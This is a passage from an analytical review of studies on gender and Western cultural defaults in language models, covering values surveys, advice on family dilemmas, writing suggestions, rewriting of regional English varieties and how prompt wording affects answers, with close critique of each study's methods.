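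A model's internal associations can affect results even when its written answers are all neutral. Some image search and ranking systems use a model's internal numbers directly, so training the model to write "person" would not change their results. The researchers raise this as a risk but did not test such a system.

### Ways of speaking and the podcast study

Teleki and colleagues looked for a masculine default in small conversational words, such as "like" and "well". They transcribed the first ten minutes of 15,117 English-language podcast episodes from 2019 and early 2020, one per show. Software classified the voices in the first 30 seconds as men's or women's, a method that will misclassify some people with unusually high or low voices.

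Another program sorted words that tend to occur together into 100 groups. One conversational group, starting with "like, know, really, going", correlated at 0.33 with women's speaking time. A second, starting with "going, know, think, get", correlated at 0.20 with men's. Five of the top ten words are the same in both groups, so the difference in style is modest.

A third group of words, which correlated weakly with men's speech, was more common in podcasts about business (a correlation of 0.24). Teleki and colleagues call this a masculine default because business pays well. But that correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation between episodes, and they had no data on what the speakers earned. The words may simply be normal in business talk, which would be enough to meet their definition of a masculine default but wouldn't show that speakers are rewarded for using them.

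They then tested one of OpenAI's embedding models. They took three-sentence passages and replaced the words associated with the speaker's gender with random words from the other gender's list. "And I was going, hey" might become "And I was like, hey". For each passage, they measured how far the change moved it towards eight words for women, such as "she" and "daughter":

Δ(women) = Σ cos(*a*, *s′*) − Σ cos(*a*, *s*)

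Here *s* is the original passage, *s′* is the altered one, and *a* is each of the eight words in turn. The cosine (cos) is higher when two texts have more similar embeddings. The same formula with eight words for men gives Δ(men), and comparing the two results shows which set of words the passage moved towards.

When men's words were swapped in, between 60% and 73% of the women's passages moved towards the words for men. The higher figure is for episodes in which only women spoke in the first 30 seconds. The equivalent figures for men's passages were 55% and 70%. The larger change for women's passages is the basis for the paper's claim, mentioned earlier, that masculine wording has a "more stable" representation.

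The evidence for this is weak. With at most 300 passages in each sample, chance could easily produce the gap between 73% and 70%. The paper is also inconsistent about the 55% figure for the men's passages, describing it once as the share that moved towards the words for women and once as the share that moved towards the words for men. If the second is right, swapping in women's words also moved most passages towards the words for men. The movement might then come from the clumsiness of random replacement and have little to do with gender. Replacing the same words with random neutral ones would test this.

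Even a clear result would be limited, because distance between embeddings shows only which texts a model represents as similar. This directly affects a search engine that ranks documents by similarity, but it doesn't measure how well a chatbot answers. Teleki and colleagues quote a 2022 study which found that the link between internal measures of bias and measures of behaviour depends heavily on how well the two tests match.

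### Where the default is female

Some results run in the opposite direction. Research by Spillner, cited by Finkley and colleagues, found that ChatGPT's stories about people at work overrepresented women in jobs that women dominate, as a stereotype would predict, but also in some jobs that men dominate. Developers may have corrected for the well-known example of the male doctor without considering the gender models assign to bears. Even LLaVA, which called 97% of hairdressers male when forced to guess, was more likely to call them female (27%) than male (8%) when describing the picture.

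Voice assistants are the most familiar exception. Siri and Alexa both launched with female voices in the United States, though Siri launched with a male voice in Britain. Apple and Amazon chose these voices, so the defaults came from product design and not from a majority pattern in training data. The female default also fits an old stereotype of women as secretaries and helpers, so it isn't necessarily a sign of equal treatment. Since 2021, Apple has asked English-speaking users to pick a voice when they set up a device, which removes the default but adds a question to setup.

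## Western defaults in values, advice and writing help

Researchers usually study a model's values by giving it a questionnaire that people around the world have already answered. The most common choice is the World Values Survey, which has asked people about their morals and beliefs since 1981 and covers more than 100 countries. Comparing the answers shows which countries' respondents the model most resembles. Researchers need separate tests to find out how it advises someone about a marriage or rewrites an email.

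### How the cultural map works

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarised the survey on a map with two axes. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include environmental protection and tolerance of foreigners and gay people. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family and authority, to secular ones.

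A country's place on the map depends on only ten questions. Among other things, they ask people how happy they are, how important God is in their lives, whether abortion is justifiable and whether they have signed a petition. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, used these questions to place five OpenAI models on the map:

1. They rebuilt the map from about 394,000 survey responses from 2005 to 2022. A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the combinations of answers that vary most, and these give each country two coordinates.
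2. They told each model to answer as "an average human being" and asked it the ten questions. For all but the oldest model, they repeated this with nine similar phrases, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen".
3. They converted the model's answers into coordinates in the same way and averaged the results.
4. They measured the straight-line distance from the model to each of 107 countries and territories:

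distance = √((*x*model − *x*country)² + (*y*model − *y*country)²)

The two coordinates capture only 39% of the variation in the survey answers, so a model can have the same coordinates as a country even if its answers differ from those of the country's people on many questions.

### Where the models landed

The five models that Tao and colleagues tested came out between 2020 and 2024, so the results are historical. All five were closest to English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe and leaned towards self-expression. GPT-4o was nearest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and furthest from Jordan, at 4.10. The models differed in how secular they were, with no trend over time. GPT-3.5 Turbo was quite secular, while GPT-4 was near the global average.

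In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) used far more of the survey. They asked one of OpenAI's GPT models each question 1,000 times, and compared its answers to 262 of the questions with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. For each country, they calculated how closely the model's answers tracked the average answers there. This similarity fell as a country's cultural distance from the United States grew, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 countries that had a distance score. It also rose with GDP per person, with a correlation of 0.85, so the study can't easily separate the effect of Western culture from that of wealth.

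They also gave the model two psychology tests. In one, the model picked which two of three things go together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. People from WEIRD societies are more likely to pair hair with beard, because both are kinds of hair, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because shampoo is used on hair. The model's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In the other, the model suggested how an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly gave personal traits, as WEIRD people tend to do, and few family or social roles.

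The two studies disagree about which Western country the models resemble. On the full survey, Atari and colleagues found their model closest to the United States and Uruguay, not Finland, and in some respects unlike any country. Western countries are also spread out on the map. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that Australia and the Nordic countries cluster near the self-expression end, while the United States is closer to the survival end. A model could answer questions about God and abortion as Finns do and still make American assumptions about restaurants.

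Newer models seem to share the lean towards self-expression. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) reports that The Economist gave the survey to 25 frontier models that year. According to a summary by the investor Tunguz (2026), most fell in the self-expression half of the map, but some were far apart, including two from the same Chinese developer. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values also persist in Chinese-built models.

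### What happens when the prompt names a country

Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country. With GPT-4o, this reduced the distance for 71% of countries. The table shows the average and some extremes.

| Country | Distance with no country named | Distance with the country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
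| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Average of all countries | 2.42 | 1.57 |

GPT-4o could evidently reproduce Jordanians' answers to these questions well, but its default answers didn't reflect this. For Finland, however, the answers it gave for Finns matched their actual answers less closely than the ones it gave for people in general.

A follow-up on open-weight models, *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), found the same overall pattern. Naming a country partly corrected the Western lean, and software that searched for better prompts often helped further, but the models' answers remained far off for some countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) used another set of cultural scales and found that the models portrayed different countries very similarly, near the middle of almost every scale.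 Such a model will look fairly accurate for any country with average values, even if it has learned nothing about that country.

### The case against survey scores

People's survey answers shift somewhat with the wording and order of the options. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (*Randomness, Not Representation*, 2025) tested whether models' answers shift so much that comparing them with the answers of people in different countries is pointless. They put 180 questions with four options each to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two open models. In some runs they reversed the order of the options, and in others they asked the models to answer with an option's number instead of its text.

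On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between 15 countries' answers was 0.114. Changing a question's format without changing its meaning often moved a model's answers by more than that. Listing the options from "disagree" to "agree" instead of from "agree" to "disagree" could therefore change which country a researcher matches a model to.

Khan and colleagues found similar instability when they had models choose between two versions of a cover letter, such as an individualist one and a collectivist one. The models' choices changed when they had to explain their reasoning first, and when they were given the role of a career coach instead of a hiring manager. The effect of the role is less worrying than the effect of explaining first, since a coach and a manager might reasonably prefer different letters.

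They also tested whether prompts could make the models answer like people from a given country. On average, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was 6.1 times the gap between different countries' answers. After software had optimised the prompts, it was still 1.9 times the gap between countries.

This comparison is probably too harsh on the models, because most individual citizens would fail it too. A country's score is an average and can fall anywhere on the scale, but a person or model picking one of four options can score only 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. If the national average is 0.5, the closest possible answer is off by 0.17, which is more than the typical difference between countries.

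Khan and colleagues' clearest example concerns Mazeika and colleagues' claim that GPT-4o values people's lives differently depending on their nationality. When Khan and colleagues forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in one country or another, it favoured some countries. When they added a "no preference" option, it chose that option every time, for every pair of 11 countries. A preference that appears only when the model can't decline to express one may be very weak, although one could argue that the model has merely learned the polite answer and that forcing a choice reveals its underlying preference.

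### What survives the objection

A model's exact position on the map is unreliable because reversing the response options can change its answers, so the difference between 0.20 from Finland and 0.45 from the Netherlands is too small to mean much. Claims that OpenAI's models were especially secular are also unreliable, since the models disagreed on that axis anyway.

The general lean towards self-expression is more secure, because it appeared in all five of OpenAI's models, in Atari and colleagues' much longer list of questions and in later tests of other companies' models. It is still open to doubt, because the ten phrases that Tao and colleagues tried changed only the description of the person answering. They didn't vary the order or format of the options, the check that Khan and colleagues found most damaging. Khan and colleagues warn, however, against reading their results as proof that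 such evaluations are fundamentally invalid. The best way to settle the matter is to look at how models behave outside surveys.

### How ChatGPT ranks places

*The silicon gaze* (Kerche, Zook and Graham, January 2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to compare places 20.3 million times. Typical questions were whether Germany or Brazil has smarter people and whether SoHo or the Upper West Side has better pizza. The questions covered 311 topics across countries, states, cities and neighbourhoods. The model had to reply with only the name of one place.

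In a university summary, *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, Kerche and Graham (2026) report that ChatGPT tended to prefer richer places, such as the United States, Western Europe and parts of East Asia. When asked "Where are people smarter?", it ranked almost all low-income countries, especially those in Africa, at the bottom. Its rankings of neighbourhoods within London, New York and Rio de Janeiro closely followed existing social and racial divides.

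This is another forced choice, so the objection about the missing neutral option fully applies. A chatbot allowed to answer freely might well have said that no country has smarter people. As with the one-word guesses about workers' gender, the answers also show how consistent a preference is, but not how strong it is. Some of the topics, such as safety, have partly factual answers that vary with income.

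Still, forced choices occur in practice. A business might use a cheap model to sort neighbourhoods for advertising or deliveries and ask for a one-word answer to save money. The audit is good evidence of what GPT-4o-mini would have done in that job in spring 2025. It is weaker support for the researchers' view that such biases are intrinsic to generative AI and that developers cannot correct them, because they audited one small model and post-training has greatly reduced some other biases, including those linked to users' names.

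### Advice on personal dilemmas

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, tested advice directly by giving ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models are newer than those in the survey studies, though all three companies have released others since. In one dilemma, a woman's husband wants her to give up her career. In another, a family is pressing someone to accept an arranged marriage, and in a third, an eldest child wants to take a job abroad while their parents are ageing.

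For nine countries, each dilemma came in three versions: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. The United States had only an English version that named no country. Two other models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a score for the country's own values, based on its answers to related questions in the World Values Survey.

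On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the country's score. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. It was widest for dilemmas about women's careers and arranged marriage, at about 1.8 points each. For a dilemma about challenging a manager, the advice was slightly more deferential than expected from the surveys.

The paper names Nigeria (+1.85) and India (+0.82) as the countries with the largest gaps and Japan (−0.43) as the only one where the advice was too collectivist, but its tables give a different order. This table averages the paper's figures over the ten dilemmas and all versions of each.

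| Country | Survey score | Advice score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.05 | 3.91 | +1.9 |
| Russia | 2.76 | 3.96 | +1.2 |
| China | 2.50 | 3.65 | +1.2 |
| Brazil | 3.24 | 4.13 | +0.9 |
| India | 2.22 | 3.04 | +0.8 |
| Germany | 3.51 | 4.22 | +0.7 |
| United States | 3.58 | 4.23 | +0.6 |
| South Korea | 3.34 | 3.87 | +0.5 |
| Mexico | 3.52 | 3.69 | +0.2 |
| Japan | 4.11 | 3.68 | −0.4 |

Russia, China and Brazil all have larger gaps than India. Indian users received the least individualist advice, which was close to the middle of the scale. The advice also scored as more individualist than Americans themselves did, so "American values" doesn't quite describe it.

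The survey scores have a more serious problem. China scores exactly 1.00 on respect for authority and Mexico exactly 5.00. According to the paper, these are the lowest and highest averages the question allows, but a country could reach them only if practically everyone gave the same extreme answer. More likely, the scale runs from the lowest-scoring country at 1 to the highest at 5. A 5 would then mean "the most individualist country on this question", whereas the models that scored the advice used 5 for "strongly individualist", so subtracting one score from the other wouldn't give a meaningful distance.

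This affects Japan most. Japan scores 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas, so the advice on those could only match the survey or fall below it. Jeripity Venkata attributes the negative gap to an old stereotype of the Japanese as hierarchical and group-minded. That explanation may be right even if the size of the gap is wrong. The models scored 4.23 on the English dilemmas when no country was given and 3.50 when the user claimed to be from Japan. They therefore moved towards collectivism for a country that is, on average, more individualist than the United States on these survey questions.

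Comparisons that leave out the survey scores are the most reliable part of the study. Adding "I am from India" to the English text lowered the advice score from 4.23 to 3.05, but adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered it only to about 3.8. The models adapted to both countries, but much more to India. The scoring models were given each user's country, which could have influenced the scores. The influence was probably small, because answers to the same English text with no country scored 4.23 when the user was labeled American and 4.17 when the user was labeled Nigerian.

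### Should advice match a national average?

Even a perfect measurement would not settle what the score should be. The audit treats any difference from the national average as misalignment, but the people in its dilemmas are not average. The woman with the career says outright that she doesn't want to give it up. Another user has had severe anxiety for almost a year, feels a need for help and has a doctor's recommendation to see a therapist, but the family objects. Most advisers in any country might tell this person to go, and the audit would count that advice as individualist.

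People who are content with local customs, such as those happy with the match their parents arranged, also have less reason to ask a chatbot for advice. A model that gave every Nigerian the average Nigerian view would therefore fail many of the Nigerians who write to it, and would probably repeat what their relatives have already told them.

One alternative is to match advice to the individual. For *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), researchers measured each participant's values and then built three AI advisers. The first gave a recommendation and reasons that both fitted the person's values. The second matched only the recommendation to those values, and the third matched only the reasons. The design takes into account that one value can lead to different actions and that people can choose the same action for different reasons. An eldest child might take the job abroad for personal freedom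 or to send money home, but the audit's scale would probably score both as leaving the family.

Another possible standard is human rights. In *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia compared five models' survey answers with both human rights principles and the values of WEIRD countries. An answer that would deny women equal treatment fails the human rights standard even if it matches the majority view in a country.

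A woman who plans to defy her husband's family still needs advice that reflects local facts, such as what the law allows where she lives, who might take her in and what she could lose. An adviser can share her values and still give bad advice by assuming that she can rent a flat on her own. The audit scored only how individualist the advice was, so it can't show whether the models got these facts right.

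### Writing suggestions for Indians and Americans

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half the participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, and could accept one by pressing Tab.

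The suggestions cut the average time per task by 35% for Indians, from 278 to 180 seconds, and by 30% for Americans, from 232 to 161 seconds. The difference between the two reductions was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the suggestions gave Americans "greater efficiency gains", but these times don't show that.

The claim depends on a different measure, which divides each person's writing speed by the number of suggestions they accepted. Indians scored lower on it, but they also accepted more suggestions (25% of those they saw, against 19% for Americans), which automatically lowers the score. The measure also uses total speed, not the increase due to the suggestions, so Americans score higher partly because they already wrote faster.

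Indians changed at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of their essays, and Americans did so in 59.4%. The researchers take this as a sign that the suggestions suited Indians less well. But they tested the difference on 100 random resamples of the same essays, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. With only 144 Indian and 116 American essays, a gap of four points could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore offers little evidence of a quality-of-service harm, at least in terms of time.

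The evidence on style is better. A simple classifier could tell Indian essays from American ones 90.6% of the time when they were written without suggestions, and 83.5% of the time when they were written with them. For the emails, which contained few references to food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, not far above guessing. According to a grammar checker, errors fell no more for Indians than for Americans, so the suggestions did more than correct mistakes.

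Part of this is general uniformity, since the suggestions also made essays within each country more alike. To see which group moved more towards the other, the researchers compared essays written with suggestions in one country with essays written without them in the other. Indians moved towards Americans' unassisted style more than Americans moved towards Indians', though both effects were small. Indians also accepted more of the model's text, which would change their writing more even if the suggestions were equally foreign to both groups.

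The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. Participants mostly ignored these suggestions. Five of the 36 Indian participants who had suggestions wrote about Christmas, almost the same share as the three of 24 who had none. Sushi appeared in three of the Indian participants' essays written with suggestions and in none written without them.

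The suggestions had a subtler effect on how participants described Indian culture. One participant writing without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps at Diwali. Another, who had suggestions, called it a time for "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which could also describe Christmas. GPT-4o did offer Indian suggestions once the text included Indian context, so a writing tool given a little information about its user might avoid much of this.

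### What models remove when they rewrite

Many people ask a model to improve what they have written. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, tested what this does to Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. They listed 108 markers of these varieties, such as "do the needful", a common phrase in Indian business letters, and the Singaporean particle "lah". They then had five small open models rewrite 1,490 emails, posts and news articles under three different instructions, and counted the markers that disappeared.

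The paper's main result is an erasure rate of 10.26%. When models were asked to make the text "more professional & grammatically correct", the rate ranged from 3.5% for Qwen3-8B to 20.5% for Mistral-7B. But the paper also reports that the five models together erased 53.1% of all markers under the same instruction.

The lower figures seem to include texts with no markers, counted as zeros, although the paper says it leaves such texts out. The collection contains only 624 markers, so at least 866 of the 1,490 texts have none, and 539 of the texts are American. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the averages for the three instructions come to 9.7%, not 10.26%. The 53.1% figure is more relevant to someone who writes "do the needful".

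| Type of marker | Example | Share erased (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness and social position | "Respected sir" becomes "Hello" | 71.5 |
| Grammar | "Discuss about" becomes "Discuss" | 56.3 |
| Vocabulary | "Revert back" becomes "Respond" | 37.1 |

The study can't show that models single out these varieties. The researchers had no list of American markers, so they couldn't measure how often the same models would replace "touch base" or "Hey guys" when told to sound professional. They also asked the models for correct grammar, and "discuss about" is an error in standard British and American English. A writer in Mumbai emailing a client in Texas may want that phrase corrected but might prefer to keep "Respected sir" in a letter to a local official, and the instruction doesn't distinguish between these cases.

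Qwen3-8B's low erasure rate may not be a success, because its output was also the least similar in meaning to the original. It may have kept the markers while changing other things. When the researchers asked the models to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions", the average erasure rate fell by 29%, so most of the loss remains even for users who know to ask.

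## How gender-associated wording in a request changes the answer

Men and women could get different answers from a model just because they ask it for different things. A comparison of their answers therefore has to start with real requests, then change the wording while keeping the task the same.

### What men and women ask for

ChatGPT accounts don't record a user's gender, so large usage studies infer it from first names. OpenAI counts a name as typically feminine or masculine only if more than 95% of people with that name are of one gender, and describes the result as "not self-identified gender". According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), the name lists include the US Social Security Administration's rankings of baby names. The method excludes users with names such as Alex. Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025) cautions that it shows broad trends and isn't an accurate measure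 of gender.

Judging by users' names, the early gender gap in ChatGPT use has closed. In early 2023, roughly 80% of weekly users had typically masculine names. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users whose names could be classified, 37% had typically feminine names in January 2024 and 52% did in July 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users with typically feminine names now account for most usage worldwide, though not in countries such as Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali.

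The evidence on topics is less consistent. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is a study by OpenAI's economists and academic co-authors. According to The Independent, it found that users with feminine names asked for more practical guidance (including tutoring and health advice) and writing help, while those with masculine names asked for more technical help (including mathematics and programming) and multimedia. A 2026 study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan with the same main title also found some differences between men's and women's topics, but none remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. This correction is necessary because a few of many comparisons will look significant by chance.

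If women do ask for more help with writing, any fault in how a model writes letters will affect them more often, even if the model treats every letter request the same way. These figures cover individual ChatGPT accounts but exclude company accounts and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, so they probably understate technical use.

### How they phrase it

The linguist Robin Lakoff argued in 1973 that women's speech contains more hedges ("maybe", "sort of"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and expressive adjectives ("lovely"). Later researchers added collective words such as "we" and "our". The evidence for these differences varies in quality. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) says that women use tag questions about twice as often as men, but the two studies it cites for this analysed dialogue from the films *Birds of Prey* and *North Country*. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review*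 (Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues, 2026) cites meta-analyses that found that men's and women's language does differ, but that the differences depend on context.

Janzen and colleagues also studied how people write to chatbots. They collected coding conversations from students and scientific staff, and compared 282 prompts by 15 men with 464 by 13 women. They combined each person's prompts before making the comparison, which matters because one woman wrote more than half of the women's prompts.

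Women used more personal pronouns than men and more hedging modal verbs, such as "can" and "could". The phrase "can you" appeared 1.38 times per 100 words in women's prompts and wasn't among the men's top three phrases. Men's prompts were somewhat more direct, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). The pronoun difference was significant (p = 0.030) only because the test was one-sided, meaning it looked for a difference only in the expected direction. The two-sided test used for directness would have given a p-value of about 0.06. Prompt length and spelling didn't differ significantly, and both men and women usually asked indirectly.

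A difference this small reveals little about any one user. The researchers trained RoBERTa, an older language model, to guess gender from the prompts and tested it on 79 new ones. It was right 62% of the time. Always guessing "male" would have been right 58% of the time, or on about three fewer prompts. A current model might do better, but most of these prompts probably contain few clues to the user's gender.

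### The same request in two styles

Van Koevering and Field tested what happens when the task stays the same and only the wording changes:

1. They took 427 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Of these, 200 asked for emails, 200 for job applications or cover letters, and 27 for resignation letters.
2. They had GPT-4 rewrite each request twice. The softened version gained hedges, tag questions, collective words and expressive adjectives, which the researchers call women-associated features. The direct version lost hedges and tag questions, and used "I" instead of "we".
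3. They gave both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model.
4. They measured each answer's length, average word length, range of vocabulary, ease of reading and school grade level. For GPT-4's answers, they also report politeness, formality and confidence.
5. They compared the complexity of the two answers to each request as a pair, so that differences between tasks would cancel out.

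For emails and job applications, the softened requests generally got answers that used shorter words and were easier to read. GPT-4's answers to them were also less formal. The results for resignation letters were weaker, as expected with only 27 requests. The paper also gives conflicting p-values for the formality of these letters, 0.033 in the text and 0.239 in an appendix. Politeness and confidence did not differ significantly for any type of document.

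The abstract also describes the answers as "shorter", which the results mostly don't support. Word count differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails, one of the 12 combinations of model and document. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a name added to each request, that difference was no longer significant. This table shows the results of the repeat, averaged over men's and women's names.

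| Measure | Emails, softened | Emails, direct | Applications, softened | Applications, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 201 | 212 | 284 | 284 |
| Letters per word | 4.92 | 4.97 | 5.27 | 5.41 |
| School grade level | 9.6 | 9.9 | 13.3 | 13.7 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 53.0 | 51.4 | 34.3 | 30.7 |

Apart from the word counts, all of these differences are statistically significant, but they are small. The grade level comes from a standard formula:

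grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Few recruiters would notice the gap of about 0.45 grades between the job applications, since adding about one word to each sentence, or one syllable to every 27 words, would produce the same difference.

### Is a plainer letter a worse one?

The formula can't distinguish a clear letter from a simplistic one. A cover letter with "used" instead of "utilised" scores lower, even though many employers would prefer it. Van Koevering and Field worry that plainer text could make women seem less competent at work, but they didn't ask people to judge the letters.

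They did ask GPT-4 to compare the authors of 105 pairs of GPT-4's own answers, all of them job applications or resignation letters.

| Which author seems more… | Softened request | Direct request | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 11 | 25 | 67 |
| Smart | 13 | 28 | 64 |
| Senior | 34 | 45 | 26 |
| Powerful | 34 | 39 | 32 |

Most pairs tied on competence and intelligence. Among the rest, the direct version won about twice as often as the other, a split that chance would produce about 3% of the time on each question. This is some evidence that the difference matters to a reader, but the reader in this test was an old AI model, and the researchers consider the test preliminary because it covered only some of the answers.

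### Problems with the rewritten requests

The softened requests were often unnatural. For example, one request for help with a sailing instructor's cover letter included the line "It's quite important to make it sound more engaging, don't you think?" Three people rated the requests for realism on a five-point scale. The direct rewrites averaged 4.33, almost the same as real requests (4.37), but the softened ones averaged 3.35. The direct and softened requests therefore differ in how natural they sound as well as in style.

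That rewrite also added the instructor's gender, which the original didn't give. The softened version mentioned "her passion for the water" and the need to make "her stand out" because GPT-4 had been instructed to use more pronouns, including "she" and "her". In cases like this, the rewrite indicated that the letter was for a woman, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of wording from the effect of stated gender.

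The style of the rewrites was also stronger than that of most real requests. Softened email requests contained an average of 0.48 tag questions, while only 0.66% of full-sentence requests in WildChat contained any. Women in Janzen and colleagues' sample differed from men mainly in using more pronouns and modal verbs, a much milder style than GPT-4 wrote.

Some of the measured difference may come from what the model writes before the letter. In the paper's main example, the model answers a direct request for an email with the email itself. When the softened request begins "Let's compose an email together", the model first says it would be happy to help and suggests starting with a basic structure. The researchers scored the text of the response, so a chatty introduction could lower the formality score even if the email below it were identical. Scoring only the finished letters would show how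 much of the difference comes from these introductions.

### Is the model copying the user's style?

A model might write plainly because the user did, which Van Koevering and Field call mirroring. To test this, they used each property of a request to predict the same property of the answer, such as the request's reading ease to predict the answer's. The strongest predictor was the number of different words in requests for job applications, which explained 34% of the variation in the number of different words in the answers. For most properties the figure was much lower. The researchers conclude that simple mirroring can't account for the differences between answers.

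This doesn't follow, because mirroring doesn't have to explain all the variation in the answers. Letters differ mainly because they are about different things. Mirroring only has to explain the part that comes from the two styles of request, and this may be tiny. If the answers to two equally large sets of requests differ by *d* standard deviations, the share of the total variation due to the style is:

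*d*² / (*d*² + 4)

For a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, this is 2.2%. A request property that explained even 3% of the variation could then account for the whole effect. A better test would put both possible causes into one equation:

answer's reading ease = *a* + *b* × (request was softened) + *c* × (request's reading ease)

Mirroring would be a sufficient explanation if *b* dropped to zero, but if *b* stayed the same, something else about the softened style would be affecting the answer. The regressions left out the *b* term, so their results don't show which is true.

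In a second test, the researchers checked whether hedges, tag questions, collective words and expressive adjectives had carried over from the requests into the answers and made the answers plainer. Some had carried over. For example, GPT-4's emails averaged 1.5 hedges after a softened request and 1.0 after a direct one. But copying these four features explained only part of the effect, and only on a few measures. A model can also copy sentence length or a conversational tone, which this test did not cover.

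The results suggest that GPT-4 mirrors some properties of a request and not others. More readable requests tended to get more readable answers, and more formal requests got more formal answers. Softened requests were 7 to 60 times as dense in politeness markers, but the answers were no more polite. Longer requests tended to get shorter answers.

Even if the model were only mirroring the tone of the request, the difference would not be harmless. An employer sees the application letter but not the request, so an applicant who is polite to a chatbot has no reason to want a less formal letter. Van Koevering and Field suggest training models to write for a document's audience instead of following the tone of the request. For a birthday message to a friend, though, the user's tone may be the best guide.

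### Wording or inferred gender?

The model could also infer that the user is a woman and write what it associates with women. Van Koevering and Field tested this by adding an instruction to sign off with one of the most common men's or women's names in the 1990 US census. The name had no significant effect on any measure of complexity, but softened wording still made the answers plainer.

The name's lack of effect counts against a gender stereotype as the explanation. If GPT-4 wrote more simply for people it took to be women, "Sign off as Mary" should have had some effect too. The test isn't conclusive, because a name is only one word at the end of a request, while the rewriting changed nearly every sentence. It also measured only the complexity of the text and a few features of wording, not the letters' claims about the applicant.

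The researchers nevertheless suggest that models may use wording as a proxy for gender, because they could detect both most accurately at the same layer of a small Llama model. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the numbers inside each of the model's 28 layers. The probes were most accurate at the fifth layer, where they distinguished softened requests from direct ones 98.8% of the time and men's names from women's 71.7% of the time.

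But one layer can hold many unrelated kinds of information. The researchers describe the two patterns as largely separate within that layer, which conflicts with the abstract's suggestion of "shared underlying mechanisms". A more informative test would apply the wording probe to requests that differ only in the name. If the probe classed requests with women's names as softened, the two patterns would share a representation. For now, the simplest explanation is that the models react to a conversational style, regardless of who uses it.

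A man who writes in that style would then get the same plain answer. Women would be affected more only to the extent that more of them write that way:

average gap between women and men = (share of women who write this way − share of men who do) × effect of the wording

If 20% of women and 10% of men softened their requests as heavily as GPT-4 did, the 0.45-grade difference in job applications would become an average gap of 0.045 grades. These percentages are made up, because nobody has measured the real ones, but they illustrate why a difference between two writing styles can't be read as a difference between women and men. The effect on people who always write that way would be larger than the average gap.

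### Code has a right answer

Janzen and colleagues found less evidence of a disadvantage in programming. They ran 34 of the prompts they had collected through seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Code quality didn't differ significantly between men's and women's prompts or between direct and indirect ones. Longer prompts produced longer code with more comments, but not better code.

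They then recruited 59 people to solve two programming problems with an AI model of their choice. In one, participants had to write a function that checks passwords. The instructions were an audio recording, so participants couldn't paste them into the chatbot and had to use their own words. In the other, they had to repair a program that counts valid hashtags.

Women submitted 39 solutions and men submitted 58. One of the paper's tables has these columns swapped, but the counts in another table match the number of AI reviews. The researchers used 11 models as reviewers, and the paper reports 429 reviews of women's code (39 × 11) and 638 of men's (58 × 11).

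The paper has another inconsistency. About 16 participants (26.5%) were women, and they could have submitted at most 32 solutions to two problems. The paper mentions three problems but describes only two, which may explain the inconsistency.

| Measure | Women's code | Men's code |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests (%) | 38.5 | 43.1 |
| Maintainability (higher is better) | 84.2 | 81.3 |
| Complexity (lower is simpler) | 6.6 | 7.6 |
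| Lines of code | 25.7 | 25.9 |
| Approved by AI reviewers (%) | 70.6 | 62.9 |

None of the first four differences is statistically significant. But with so few solutions, the true pass rate for women could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 points lower than men's to 15 points higher. The study shows no sign of a large disadvantage, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

### Did AI reviewers favour women?

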